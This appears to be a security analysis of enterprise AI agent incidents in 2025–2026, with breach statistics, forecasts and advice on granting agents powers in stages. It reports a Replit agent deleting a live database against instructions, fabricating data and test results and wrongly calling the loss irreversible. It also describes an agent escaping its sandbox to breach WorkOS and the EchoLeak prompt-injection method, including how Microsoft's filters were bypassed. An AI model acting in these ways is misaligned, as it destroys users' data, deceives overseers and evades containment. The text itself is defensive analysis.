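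From the start, the banks capped a single contactless payment at £10 and required a PIN after several payments in a row. The card and the payment terminal enforced these limits, so they didn't depend on a shop assistant's judgement. The banks raised the cap in steps, reaching £100 in 2021, after seeing how much fraud each level produced. They had good reason to be careful, since they normally refund customers for fraudulent payments. The camera makers and most owners of open buckets didn't have to cover other people's losses in this way.

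Contactless payment was also easier to secure. A few card companies wrote the technical standards, the cards did only one thing, and a thief has to steal them one at a time. The slow start gave banks several years to learn before most customers were using the cards. Firms racing to match a rival's agent may not have that time. But the rollout shows that a product can spread quickly, partly through imitation, without a wave of incidents if someone limits the possible loss before launch and has to pay when the limit fails.

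## Incidents involving enterprise agents in 2025 and 2026

Agents have a much shorter record of incidents than websites or cloud storage, but several of the firms involved have published detailed accounts. Eight cases cover the main ways things have gone wrong. In some, attackers stole a credential, tampered with a supplier's software or planted instructions in text that an agent read. In others, the agent made a damaging mistake with no attacker involved. The other two began with a system that anyone on the internet could reach.

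| Incident | What went wrong | Actual harm or research |
|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | Attackers stole credentials from a supplier | Actual harm at hundreds of firms |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Attackers altered a supplier's software | Actual attack |
| EchoLeak, public in June 2025 | Instructions hidden in an email | Research demonstration |
| Replit, July 2025 | Agent error | Actual harm, mostly reversed |
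| Public screenshots, September 2026 | Agent error | Actual exposure of customer records |
| Coding assistant, November 2026 | Agent error | Actual leak of passwords |
| OpenClaw, early 2026 | Agents open to the internet | Mostly exposure, with some reported break-ins |
| WorkOS, October 2026 | Internal tool open to the internet | Actual harm, caused by an outsider's agent |

These cases became public because a firm had to tell its customers or because a researcher or journalist chose to write about them, so they are a poor guide to how often each kind of failure happens.

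### A stolen credential: Drift

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. It connects to a company's other systems, often including Salesforce, where many firms keep customer records. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, had bought Drift the year before the breach, according to The Record.

Attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to an investigation by the security firm Mandiant reported in SecurityWeek's *Salesloft GitHub Account Compromised Months Before Salesforce Attack*. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the credentials that connected Drift to its customers. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the thefts to between 8 and 18 August and think the thieves mainly wanted more credentials, such as passwords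 and cloud keys left in the stolen records. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have lost data.

Cloudflare (2025), a company that protects websites from attack, reported that an intruder logged in to its Salesforce account with the stolen credential on 12 August. The intruder spent several days counting records and learning how the support team worked, then copied the text of the company's support cases on 17 August in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the theft six days later from Salesforce and Salesloft. The stolen text included customers' contact details and 104 access tokens for Cloudflare's own services. Cloudflare replaced all the tokens and saw no suspicious use of them. It also had to disconnect every outside program that used its Salesforce data and reconnect them one by one.

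Cloudflare now advises other firms to give connected programs the least access they need, replace their credentials often, and watch for large exports. Any of these measures would probably have reduced Cloudflare's own losses, since Drift, which chats with website visitors, shouldn't need to export every support case. Nobody tricked Drift's language model, and an add-on without AI would have led to the same breach if it had held the same credential.

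More than a dozen security companies were among the victims, including CyberArk, whose main business is protecting credentials, and Rubrik, which later supported the Economist Enterprise survey about firms deploying agents too fast. If companies like these gave an add-on broad, lasting access, doing so was probably normal practice even among careful firms, so haste is a poor explanation for the customers' security gaps. Salesloft's part is harder to judge because, as CyberScoop noted, the company hadn't explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account.

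### A compromised supplier: LiteLLM

LiteLLM is free software that lets a program use language models from many AI companies through one connection, and some agent frameworks and MCP servers depend on it. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions to the public library from which programmers install Python code. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the altered versions searched the machines they were installed on for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, then sent what they found to a server unrelated to LiteLLM.

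The library's operators blocked the altered versions after about 40 minutes. Anyone who installed LiteLLM in that time without specifying a version could have received an altered version, including firms that got LiteLLM only as part of other agent software. Customers who used LiteLLM's official packaged version were safe, because it specifies the exact version of each component.

LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on their machines. It stopped releasing new versions for six days and brought in Mandiant to investigate. *Security Townhall Updates*, a later account by the founders, Dholakia and Jaff, describes how the company was changing its release process to build each release in an isolated environment.

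Taking more time might not have helped LiteLLM, which believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it ran on its own code. LiteLLM's customers who updated most slowly were the safest that day, but slow updating leaves known flaws open for longer. A firm can avoid both problems by staying on a chosen version and updating it deliberately, but someone has to keep doing this for as long as the agent runs. Firms in no hurry neglect this too, because the work isn't urgent until an attack like this one happens.

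### Injected instructions: EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the emails and files they can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending an employee one email.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the method in *EchoLeak*. The email looked like ordinary business but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked about something confidential, Copilot could retrieve the email along with the confidential files and follow the email's instructions. Copilot's answer would then contain the confidential details in a form that the employee's software automatically sent to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click anything and would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

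Copilot lacked a firm separation between text from strangers and the company's own documents, which Reddy and Gujral class as a failure of least privilege. The researchers also got past three other defences Microsoft had built: a filter for suspicious instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of the only sites Copilot could load images from.

Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, a month before the flaw was made public. Customers did not have to do anything. The flaw's entry in a public register, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists exploitation as "none". EchoLeak was therefore a research demonstration, although Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known prompt injection to extract data from an AI product in commercial use.

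Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, said that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations open to the attack, according to Windows Central. A firm that had spent a year planning its rollout but kept the defaults would have been as exposed as one that switched Copilot on in an afternoon. Microsoft may have moved too fast, but it had tried to block this kind of attack. More testing before launch might have found this route but missed others.

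### Mistakes with no attacker

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software. In July 2025 the agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing it. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent reportedly produced fake data and false test results. The agent wrote that nobody could restore the database, but Lemkin restored it by hand.

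News reports focused on the agent's apology, which described it as having panicked. That is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model generates such explanations the same way it generates any other text. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained more usefully that an agent doing development work had been able to delete live data. The freeze on changes was an instruction to the model, and nothing in the database enforced it.

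The lasting damage was small. Lemkin lost time, and Replit offered a refund, according to SFist (2025). Within five days of Lemkin's complaint, Masad had announced that Replit would automatically separate test and live databases and improve rollback. Software teams have kept the two kinds of database separate for decades. Replit could start adding this control within days, so it had probably left it out because other work came first. This is the clearest example of a vendor's haste among the eight cases. But careful firms can also lose data this way. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts code for software teams, deleted a live database by mistake, and the company lost about six hours of data.

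In two later cases, agents disclosed information instead of deleting it. In September 2026 Glow found more than 13,000 screenshots that coding agents had placed in public code repositories (Corvin, 2026, *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*). Some showed customer records or unreleased features. Coding agents often take screenshots to check how a page looks, and these agents could publish them without a person's approval. Deleting a screenshot doesn't remove the copies that others have made.

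The average was about 38 screenshots per firm. When 343 firms have the same problem, the most likely explanation is something they share, such as the tools' default behavior. Haste is a less likely explanation, since presumably only some of the firms were in a hurry.

In November, *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) described a coding assistant that couldn't find its settings file during a routine code review. The assistant instead read all the settings on the computer and leaked live passwords. It made similar mistakes in ten sessions because warnings from one session didn't carry over to the next.

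The missing control was again least privilege, since a program that reviews code doesn't need live passwords. But developers were leaving passwords in settings files long before agents existed, often at well-run companies. The agent turned this old weakness into a leak, but its owner could have had the same weakness without rushing to deploy anything.

### Systems that anyone could reach

OpenClaw is a personal assistant designed for one person to run on their own computer and control through messaging apps. It can read files, use the owner's accounts and run commands, so anyone who takes control of it can do the same. Many people instead ran it on servers that anyone on the internet could reach.

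Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted 21,639 OpenClaw installations exposed online on 31 January 2026. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported more than 135,000 by 12 February. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of about 500,000 in late March. Researchers used different search methods, so some of this growth came from better searching.

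eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* reports that most of these installations still required an access token. According to *ASTELD*, attackers could directly exploit more than 15,000 of the 500,000, or about 3%. The OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026) reports that researchers had confirmed break-ins and data theft in several countries, but the entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage and gives no number of victims. The scans can't show how many installations belonged to companies.

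Researchers disagree about whether users or OpenClaw's default settings left installations open to the internet. Censys found that OpenClaw accepts connections only from the owner's machine unless somebody changes the setting, which would mean that users exposed their own installations, as many owners of cloud storage did. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, found that OpenClaw accepts connections from anywhere by default, as Techzine reports, which would be the same mistake MongoDB made. Different versions or installation methods might explain the difference.

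Haste explains the OpenClaw case better than it explains most of the others. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, about six a day. Fixes for the first serious flaws were available on 29 January, yet most of the installations that SecurityScorecard found were running older versions. People adopted the software faster than its developers could secure it or its users could update it, and its popularity was probably part of the attraction. But the adopters were often individuals trying a new tool. An employee who installs OpenClaw because friends have it is imitating them, though that differs from a company copying a competitor.

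SecurityScorecard concluded that automation was amplifying familiar failures such as open interfaces and weak logins, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The breach at WorkOS, which sells login systems to software developers, fits that description. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) summarises WorkOS's own bulletins. On 25 October 2026 an intruder entered an internal sales tool that was open to the internet, and on 30 October copied customer records in bulk. WorkOS noticed the unusual number of queries that day and closed off public access to the tool.

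A security researcher then came forward. An AI agent that the researcher was testing on hacking exercises had escaped from its isolated environment and reached WorkOS. WorkOS also listed four controls that had failed in its own systems. Its monitoring worked better than Cloudflare's had, since it detected the bulk copying on the same day and without help.

The breach is weak evidence about companies rushing to deploy agents, because the agent belonged to somebody else and the open tool was ordinary software of a kind that companies have left open for decades. Agents were also the intruders in some other incidents that autumn. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes agents reaching the AI company's systems through third-party software.

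### How agent incidents compare with other breaches

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between October 2024 and November 2025, collected from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police and insurers. Excluding breaches caused by errors or by insiders misusing their access, attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of cases and through stolen credentials in 13%. A third party was involved in 48% of all breaches, and the number of such breaches rose 60% in a year. The categories overlap, so Drift would count as both a third-party breach and a case of stolen credentials.

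Firms also became slower at fixing flaws that attackers were known to exploit. The median time to fully fix one rose from 32 days to 43, and the share that firms had fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%. The median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix than a year earlier, and agents add to that workload.

Drift and LiteLLM resemble ordinary breaches in that both came through a supplier and the attackers were after credentials. EchoLeak is more unusual, because the attacker would have needed neither a stolen password nor a malicious program. A single supplier can also affect the totals. If contributors had reported each of Drift's 700 possible victims as a separate breach, those reports would make up about 3% of Verizon's 22,000 breaches.

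In IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* study, more than 20% of organisations reported a breach that targeted their AI models or applications (IBM, 2026), compared with 13% in the *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (IBM, 2025). But all 602 organisations in the 2026 study had suffered a breach of some kind. If 5% of all firms have a breach in a given year and a fifth of those breaches involve AI, about 1% of all firms have an AI-related breach. IBM's category also covers chatbots and other AI systems, so the share involving agents must be smaller.

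The most common causes were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (27%). According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), prompt injection incidents cost $5.89 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Only about 120 organisations reported an AI-related breach, and prompt injection accounted for only some of those, so one very expensive case could explain much of the difference.

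Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls for their AI. Only 40% of all the organisations studied used access controls on AI models and data. If both figures measure the same thing, about 31% of the organisations without such controls had an AI-related breach, compared with 4% of those with them. This is some of the best evidence that control gaps lead to harm, but it is still weak, because firms that have just had a breach have looked hard for what was missing, while others may assume that their controls work.

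### How many breaches involve a company's own agent

Nobody publishes a reliable count of incidents involving enterprise agents. Verizon sorts the causes of incidents into seven categories, such as hacking, malware and error, and none of them is for agents. A theft like the one from Drift's customers would count as hacking. Regulators have few cases on record. In September 2026 Spain's data protection agency was investigating what *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes as the first report of its kind. In that case the agent was the attacker's tool.

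The true number of incidents is probably higher than the public record shows. When an agent uses an employee's login, investigators may blame the employee, and a firm without logs may never learn that its agent was involved. *AI Agents Accessed Corporate Data Without Detection, India Warns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that India's national cyber agency warned in October that agents had accessed confidential company data undetected. But headlines can also exaggerate an agent's role, as when reports call Drift an AI breach although the AI was not at fault.

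Some surveys find that nearly every firm has had an incident involving an agent. These figures can't be read as breach rates, partly because "incident" can mean anything from a stolen database to an email sent to the wrong customer. The surveys also tend to cover only firms that already run agents, and may count suspected incidents and failed attacks.

A survey of large firms would find that nearly all had had an incident in the past year even if agents rarely went wrong. Companies in the IBM Institute for Business Value survey run about 1,200 agents each on average. If each agent had a 0.3% chance a year of doing something its owner would call an incident, a firm with 1,200 agents would have a 97% chance of at least one, while a firm with five would have a 1.5% chance.

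Verizon counts an event as a breach only if an unauthorised person is confirmed to have obtained data. About 9,000 of its 31,000 incidents didn't qualify. Replit's deleted database wouldn't qualify either, because nobody outside saw the records. Of the eight cases, Drift and WorkOS most clearly meet the definition, and the victim's own agent didn't make a mistake or follow an attacker's instructions in either one.

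## Forecasting the pattern of incidents

Eight incidents are too few to reveal a trend. A forecast can instead start from the two things that determine how many there will be:

*incidents per month = exposed agents × monthly chance that each is hit*

An exposed agent has at least one control gap that could lead to a loss through an attack or a mistake. An incident is an actual loss of data, money or service through a firm's own agent, or through the credentials and connections the agent uses. This includes the thefts from Drift's customers but not the WorkOS breach, where the agent belonged to an outsider.

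If 10,000 agents are exposed and each has a 0.5% chance of an incident in a given month, there will be 50 incidents a month on average. If the number of agents doubles to 20,000 and the chance rises to 1%, there will be 200. A forecaster who expected incidents to grow in proportion to the number of agents would have predicted 100.

Each agent's chance of an incident is likely to rise with the number of agents, because attackers can earn more from each attack they develop. Suppose criminals would need $200,000 to build an automated attack on one popular agent platform, and the attack would work on 1% of exposed agents and earn $1,500 from each. It would earn only $150,000 from 10,000 exposed agents, but $300,000 from 20,000, which would make it worth building. Incidents would fall again if platforms closed the common gaps. If only 2,000 neglected agents stayed exposed, there would be 40 incidents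 a month, even if each agent's monthly chance had doubled to 2% because nobody was monitoring it.

Exposure is growing quickly, though nobody knows how quickly. The research firm Gartner (2026) predicts that the average company in the global Fortune 500 will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Those 500 companies employ about 70 million people, so that would be roughly one agent per employee. The forecast is also about 90 times what the companies in IBM's survey of technology executives expect to run in 2027, so either it is too high or Gartner is counting much smaller things as agents. But if the number of agents grew ten-thousandfold, the chance of an incident per agent could fall by 99% and there would still be a hundred times as many incidents.

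### The honeymoon effect

Programmers usually find most of a program's ordinary bugs soon after its release, but the first security flaw often takes longer to find than the second. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including Windows and Firefox. They compared the time from a release to its first publicly reported exploitable flaw with the time from the first flaw to the second. The first wait was longer in 62% of releases, compared with the roughly 50% expected if people found flaws at a constant rate. The median first wait was 110 days, and the median release had a first wait 1.54 times as long as its second.

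Clark and colleagues called this quiet period the honeymoon and argued that it lasts until attackers become familiar with the software. Seventy-seven percent of the first flaws also affected earlier versions, so they weren't new or easy to find. Code that attackers already knew had a shorter honeymoon than new code. The quiet can be misleading, as it was with Windows. Microsoft credited its new development process when researchers found 66 flaws in Windows Vista in its first year, compared with 119 in Windows XP over the same period. But XP was six years old by then, and researchers had found only 28 flaws in its own first year.

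The study counted published flaws, not attacks, and its analysis of old code left out configuration errors, which many control gaps resemble. An attacker doesn't need months of study to use a key somebody pasted into a public file. The older parts of an agent, such as its keys, logins and web servers, therefore probably get little or no honeymoon, but the newer parts, such as the text it reads and the tools it chooses between, may still be in one.

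The honeymoon also misleads imitators. A firm that waits a year to see how its rivals' agents turn out mostly sees the quiet period, and will take the lack of attacks as evidence that agents are safe. By the time it deploys its own, attackers will know more about agents than they did when the rivals started.

### Five predictions

The probabilities in the table are rough judgements based on the three earlier rushes and on what has happened with agents so far.

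| Prediction | Probability | What would refute it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gaps, such as permanent keys and excess permissions, cause most incidents | 85% | In more than half of at least 100 investigated incidents, the attacker had to mislead the model |
| Losses cluster at shared suppliers | 80% | Fewer than half of the firms known to have had an incident in 2027 and 2028 were hit along with at least ten others through the same supplier |
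| A few very large cases dominate the total cost | 75% | In insurers' records, the costliest tenth of incidents accounts for less than half the losses |
| Incidents through a gap fall once platforms close it by default | 60% | A large platform changes a default by the end of 2027, and a year later its customers have as many incidents through that gap as before |
| Some old gaps stay open for years | 90% | Of the keys in public MCP settings files that worked when GitGuardian counted them, fewer than one in ten still work |

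Most incidents will probably come from ordinary security gaps rather than from attacks that mislead the model. Mirai spread with a list of 62 passwords, and most published SQL injection attacks used the simplest possible text. Of the eight agent cases, only EchoLeak, a research demonstration, depended on misleading the model. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) reports that it made almost no difference whether a company ran an open-source or a proprietary model, as one would expect if the weaknesses are mostly in the systems around the model. The main reason for doubt is that a firm without logs may never discover an injection. The test counts every injection against the prediction, because an injected agent with excess permissions also has an ordinary gap, and counting such cases as support would make the prediction almost impossible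 to refute.

**Shared suppliers.** The MOVEit flaw and the Drift theft each hit hundreds of firms or more through one supplier. Third parties are also involved in a growing share of breaches in general. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reports that this share had doubled in a year, from 15% to 30%, and a year later it was 48%. According to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026*, confirmed breaches in Verizon's data rose over that last year from 12,195 to more than 22,000. The number involving a third party therefore nearly tripled, from about 3,700 to about 10,600, although some of that increase may come from better reporting.

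Clustering makes the incident record hard to interpret. Suppose the 10,000 exposed agents depend on ten suppliers with 1,000 agents each, and each supplier has a 0.5% chance a month of a breach that hits all its customers. The average is still 50 incidents a month, but about 95% of months have none, and there is a 55% chance of a whole year with none, so a calm 2027 would be weak evidence that agents are safe.

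A few very large cases may account for most of the losses from agent incidents. Heartland's breach cost nearly thirty times IBM's current average for a breach. For agents the evidence is thin, because the published figures are averages. Joos gives $5.33 million for incidents involving AI and $4.70 million for the rest. If 99 incidents cost $100,000 each and one cost $520 million, the average would also be about $5.3 million, with a single case making up 98% of the total. Past editions of IBM's study also left the very largest breaches out of the average, which would hide the pattern. The best reason to expect it is that agents' permissions are uneven. Most agents can reach one team's records, while a few at large suppliers hold credentials for systems at thousands of companies.

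Amazon's block on public storage buckets is the model for safer defaults. The nearest equivalents for agents are Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak and Replit's separation of test and live databases, but nobody measured incidents before and after either change.

The probability is only 60% because a new default often leaves existing agents unchanged while the number of new ones keeps growing. Suppose a platform has 10,000 agents, each with a 1% monthly chance of an incident through some security gap, or 100 incidents a month in total. The platform then introduces a default that cuts the chance to 0.2% for new agents, and customers add 40,000 of them. The old agents still produce 100 incidents a month and the new ones add 80, so incidents rise by 80% even though each new agent has a fifth of the risk. The number falls only if the platform also changes existing agents, or if growth slows.

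**Old gaps.** Criminals were still exploiting SQL injection in MOVEit decades after the fix was public, and most of the leaked credentials that GitGuardian retested still worked years later. Firms' abandoned pilots are likely to leave more such gaps. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects attackers to use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. That could shorten the life of old credentials, because firms quickly replace those that thieves have used against them. But most firms would probably have to be robbed this way for the prediction to fail.

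### What differs from the earlier rushes

Some differences between agents and earlier technologies should bring incidents sooner, while others should help firms recover faster.

Attackers now have agents as well, which raises the chance that each exposed system is hit. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software designed for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. These programs search exhaustively, learn from each failure and cost little to run, but they are noisy, so defenders can easily detect them for now. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC thinks good security practice would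 have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

The rise is very recent, and its size is unclear because Martin gives no figures. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, as late as 3 November, officials were saying that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly found flaws. IBM's study, whose data end in February 2026, found that AI had helped attackers in one in four malicious breaches, up 56% in a year. Most of those cases involved faked voices or videos and AI-written malware, not agents.

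AI should also shorten the time before attackers find and exploit a company's weaknesses. The NCSC warns that attackers can find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that the time attackers take to exploit a known flaw has shrunk from months to hours. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models have now solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which contains no planted flaw.

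Agents also make mistakes without any attacker, and these can cause incidents from the first day. The more an agent does, the more likely an incident becomes. If one refund in 100,000 goes badly wrong, an agent that handles 5,000 a month has about a 5% chance of an incident that month, and one that handles 50,000 has about a 39% chance. Better models make fewer mistakes per refund, but firms also trust them with more refunds, so it isn't clear whether incidents will become more or less common.

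Prompt injection slows the eventual decline in incidents because no vendor can yet ship a default that removes it, as web frameworks largely did for SQL injection. Narrow permissions still limit the damage from each successful attack, so the lack of such a default raises the number of incidents more than the total damage.

A few companies, however, supply most of the models and office software that agents depend on, and unlike most camera makers they can update all their customers at once. Gaps in the vendors' own products should therefore close faster than in earlier rushes. This reach also strengthens the prediction that incidents will cluster, because a bad update would spread to customers just as quickly.

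AI is also finding and repairing flaws, which should reduce incidents in the long run but may increase them at first. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in October 2026. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes work with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems and detect threats. But every published patch shows attackers what was broken, and customers stay exposed until they install it. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* tells organisations to get ready for patches that will address decades of technical debt. Many aren't ready. IBM found that more than half of organisations use agents to detect and contain threats, but only 18% use them to deal with vulnerabilities.

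Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term because defensive systems that act on their own aren't mature enough to rely on (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*; and later reports). With agents, patches also can't close the control gaps that depend on each customer's choices.

### How published forecasts have done

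Analysts have been publishing forecasts about agents since 2024, and some are now due. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecast that an agentic AI deployment would cause a public breach and lead to employee dismissals. The first half looks right, if customer records that coding agents posted in public code repositories count as a breach. The second half is still unresolved, because firms rarely announce why somebody left. But the forecast was easy to get right, so its success is little evidence of how common incidents are. Even if only 1,000 agents were exposed worldwide and each had a 0.5% monthly chance of an incident, at least one incident within a year would be practically certain.

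Forrester (2025) also expected companies to put off a quarter of their planned AI spending until 2027 because of weak financial returns. Nobody can check this forecast until companies report what they spent. If it is right, exposure will have grown more slowly than vendors hoped.

Gartner (2025) predicted that "death by AI" legal claims would exceed 2,000 by the end of 2026, which is the end of this month. Gartner (2026) repeated the figure in April and specified that it was worldwide. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the threshold as 1,000 and described the claims as covering everything from self-driving car accidents to bad medical advice. Courts don't classify cases under that heading, so anyone checking the forecast must first decide which claims count. Few of them would concern a company's refund agent in any case.

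Gartner (2025) predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, still a year away, because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. The closest evidence is EMA's finding that firms had shelved or dropped 30% of their pilots, although companies run pilots partly to find out which ones to drop. In a survey by Gartner (2025), 45% of marketing technology leaders with agents said that vendors' agents fell short of the promised performance, but disappointed customers don't always cancel. The forecast seems to be on course. Cancellation reduces exposure only if somebody also revokes the agent's access. If companies cancel 4,000 of 10,000 projects and a quarter of the cancelled agents still have valid credentials, 1,000 agents remain exposed with nobody in charge of them.

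Gartner's best-known forecast was at first mainly about attackers using AI agents as weapons, but it is now about breaches through the victims' own agents. Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2028, 25% of enterprise breaches would trace back to abuse of AI agents, and described outside attackers and disgruntled employees creating agents to do harm. In June 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that 25% of breaches would come through "agent-based attack surfaces" because of poor machine identities and weak policy controls.

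The score depends heavily on which version applies. The spread of AI-assisted attacks in late 2026 makes the first plausible. The second looks too high, because even IBM's much broader category of AI-related breaches reaches only about 20%. Verizon doesn't count agents separately, so even a correct forecast would be hard to confirm.

The forecasts of exposure have similar problems. In June 2025 Gartner expected 33% of enterprise software applications to include agentic AI by 2028. Two months later, Gartner (2025) expected 40% to have "task-specific AI agents" by the end of 2026. The terms differ slightly, but the two forecasts can hardly both be good estimates of the same trend. Gartner also warned in June that many vendors were relabelling chatbots and older automation as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did. If the relabelled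 products count, the 40% forecast may well come true without exposure growing nearly as much.

Gartner (2026) predicted in April that 25% of companies' generative AI applications would have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. If incidents occurred at random and at the same average rate in every application, those shares would correspond to averages of about 2.3 incidents per application in 2025 and 3.4 in 2028. That average would rise by a little over 40% in three years, so most of the growth in incidents would come from growth in the number of applications.

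Experian, which helps companies respond to breaches, warned that agents could overtake human error as the leading cause of breaches in 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Agents Could Overtake Human Error as Leading Cause of Data Breaches* (2026). The word "could" means the forecast can't be proved wrong, but it looks unlikely. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that people contributed to 62% of breaches. That figure is for 2025 and overstates human error because it includes employees whom attackers tricked, but agents would still need to cause many more breaches to overtake it.

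The NCSC has made the best forecast so far, one that explained how attackers would get their tools. In an assessment of the threat up to 2027, it judged that most groups other than the most capable states would almost certainly repurpose commercial and open-source models, and that capable open models would likely make such tools easier to build. The attacks it reported in November 2026 came largely from ready-made hacking programs running on cheap open models.

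## What slows the debt or repays it

A firm's security debt stops growing when the firm closes control gaps as fast as its new agents open them. It can slow or repay the debt by launching fewer agents, launching each one with fewer gaps, closing gaps faster, or retiring agents. How hard it tries depends on how much of the loss from an open gap it expects to bear itself.

| Force | Who applies it | What it changes |
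|---|---|---|
| Staged adoption | The firm deploying the agent | Gaps per new agent, and the loss each gap can cause |
| Secure defaults | Platform vendors | Gaps per new agent |
| Demands in contracts | Customers, acting on vendors | Gaps per new agent, and the price of closing them |
| Insurance | Insurers | The firm's share of the losses, and how many agents it launches |
| Liability and regulation | Courts and regulators | The firm's share of the losses |
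| Peer comparison | Whoever collects and publishes the figures | Gaps closed each month |

No study seems to have measured how any of these affects the gaps in controls on agents. The evidence comes from older technologies, surveys and one simulation.

### Granting powers in stages

On 1 May 2026, the day Microsoft put Agent 365 on general sale, six national cyber agencies published joint advice on adopting agents. Two are American, including CISA, and the others are from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain (CISA, 2026). In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the agencies sort the risks into five categories.

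| Risk | What can go wrong | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or somebody steals its identity | It can change the account that receives the shop's takings |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | The payment system checks the agent's permission once a day, not for each refund |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker steers it | It clears the queue by paying everyone |
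| Structural | Failures spread between connected agents and tools | The courier's agent wrongly reports parcels lost, and the shop's agent refunds them |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the decision that caused the harm | The payment records name an employee |

One of the agencies' scenarios closely resembles the shop. A company lets an agent sort customer support tickets and adds another firm's scheduling tool without checking the tool's privileges. An attacker takes over the tool, uses the agent's old permissions to reach customer accounts, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

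The agencies advise firms to use agents only for low-risk tasks without sensitive data, and to give them little access at first and widen it in steps. They also advise firms to consider simpler options, including dropping the task. The shop could pack its kettles better so that fewer arrive cracked. It could also replace most refund emails with a web form that checks the order date and price by fixed rules. Customers could still lie on the form, but nothing they wrote could make it skip the order check.

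If the emails are too varied for a form, the shop could grant the agent's powers like this.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Most a hijacker could take in an hour without a clerk's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Look up the order in question and draft replies for a clerk to send | Nothing |
| Proposing | Send replies from fixed templates and propose refunds to a clerk | Nothing |
| Small refunds | Refund up to £20 to the original card, at most 20 times an hour | £400 |
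| Full service | Refund up to £100 alone and £200 with approval, with a clerk approving every refund after the fiftieth in an hour | £5,000 |

The payment and mail systems enforce each limit, so the agent can't move itself up a stage. Someone other than the support manager decides when it moves up, after checking that the next stage's controls work. Nobody did this for the pilot that grew into a full refund service without a launch.

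A clean record at one stage is only limited evidence that the agent is safe to expand. If it handles 1,000 refunds without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be about 0.3%, or 15 a month once it handles 5,000 refunds a month. Attackers may also not have noticed the agent yet. The stages protect the shop mainly by limiting its losses while it learns how the agent performs.

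They also make waiting cheaper. In the earlier example, a retailer that held back an agent for two months to add the controls lost $6,000 in savings, while launching at once cost $800 a month in expected losses until it closed the gaps. If it launches a drafting version for those two months, with half the savings and a tenth of the expected losses, it ends up $2,840 better off than if it had waited. Launching the full agent at once does better only if the retailer closes the gaps within about four months, and with 180 older gaps in the queue, closing them would take seven.

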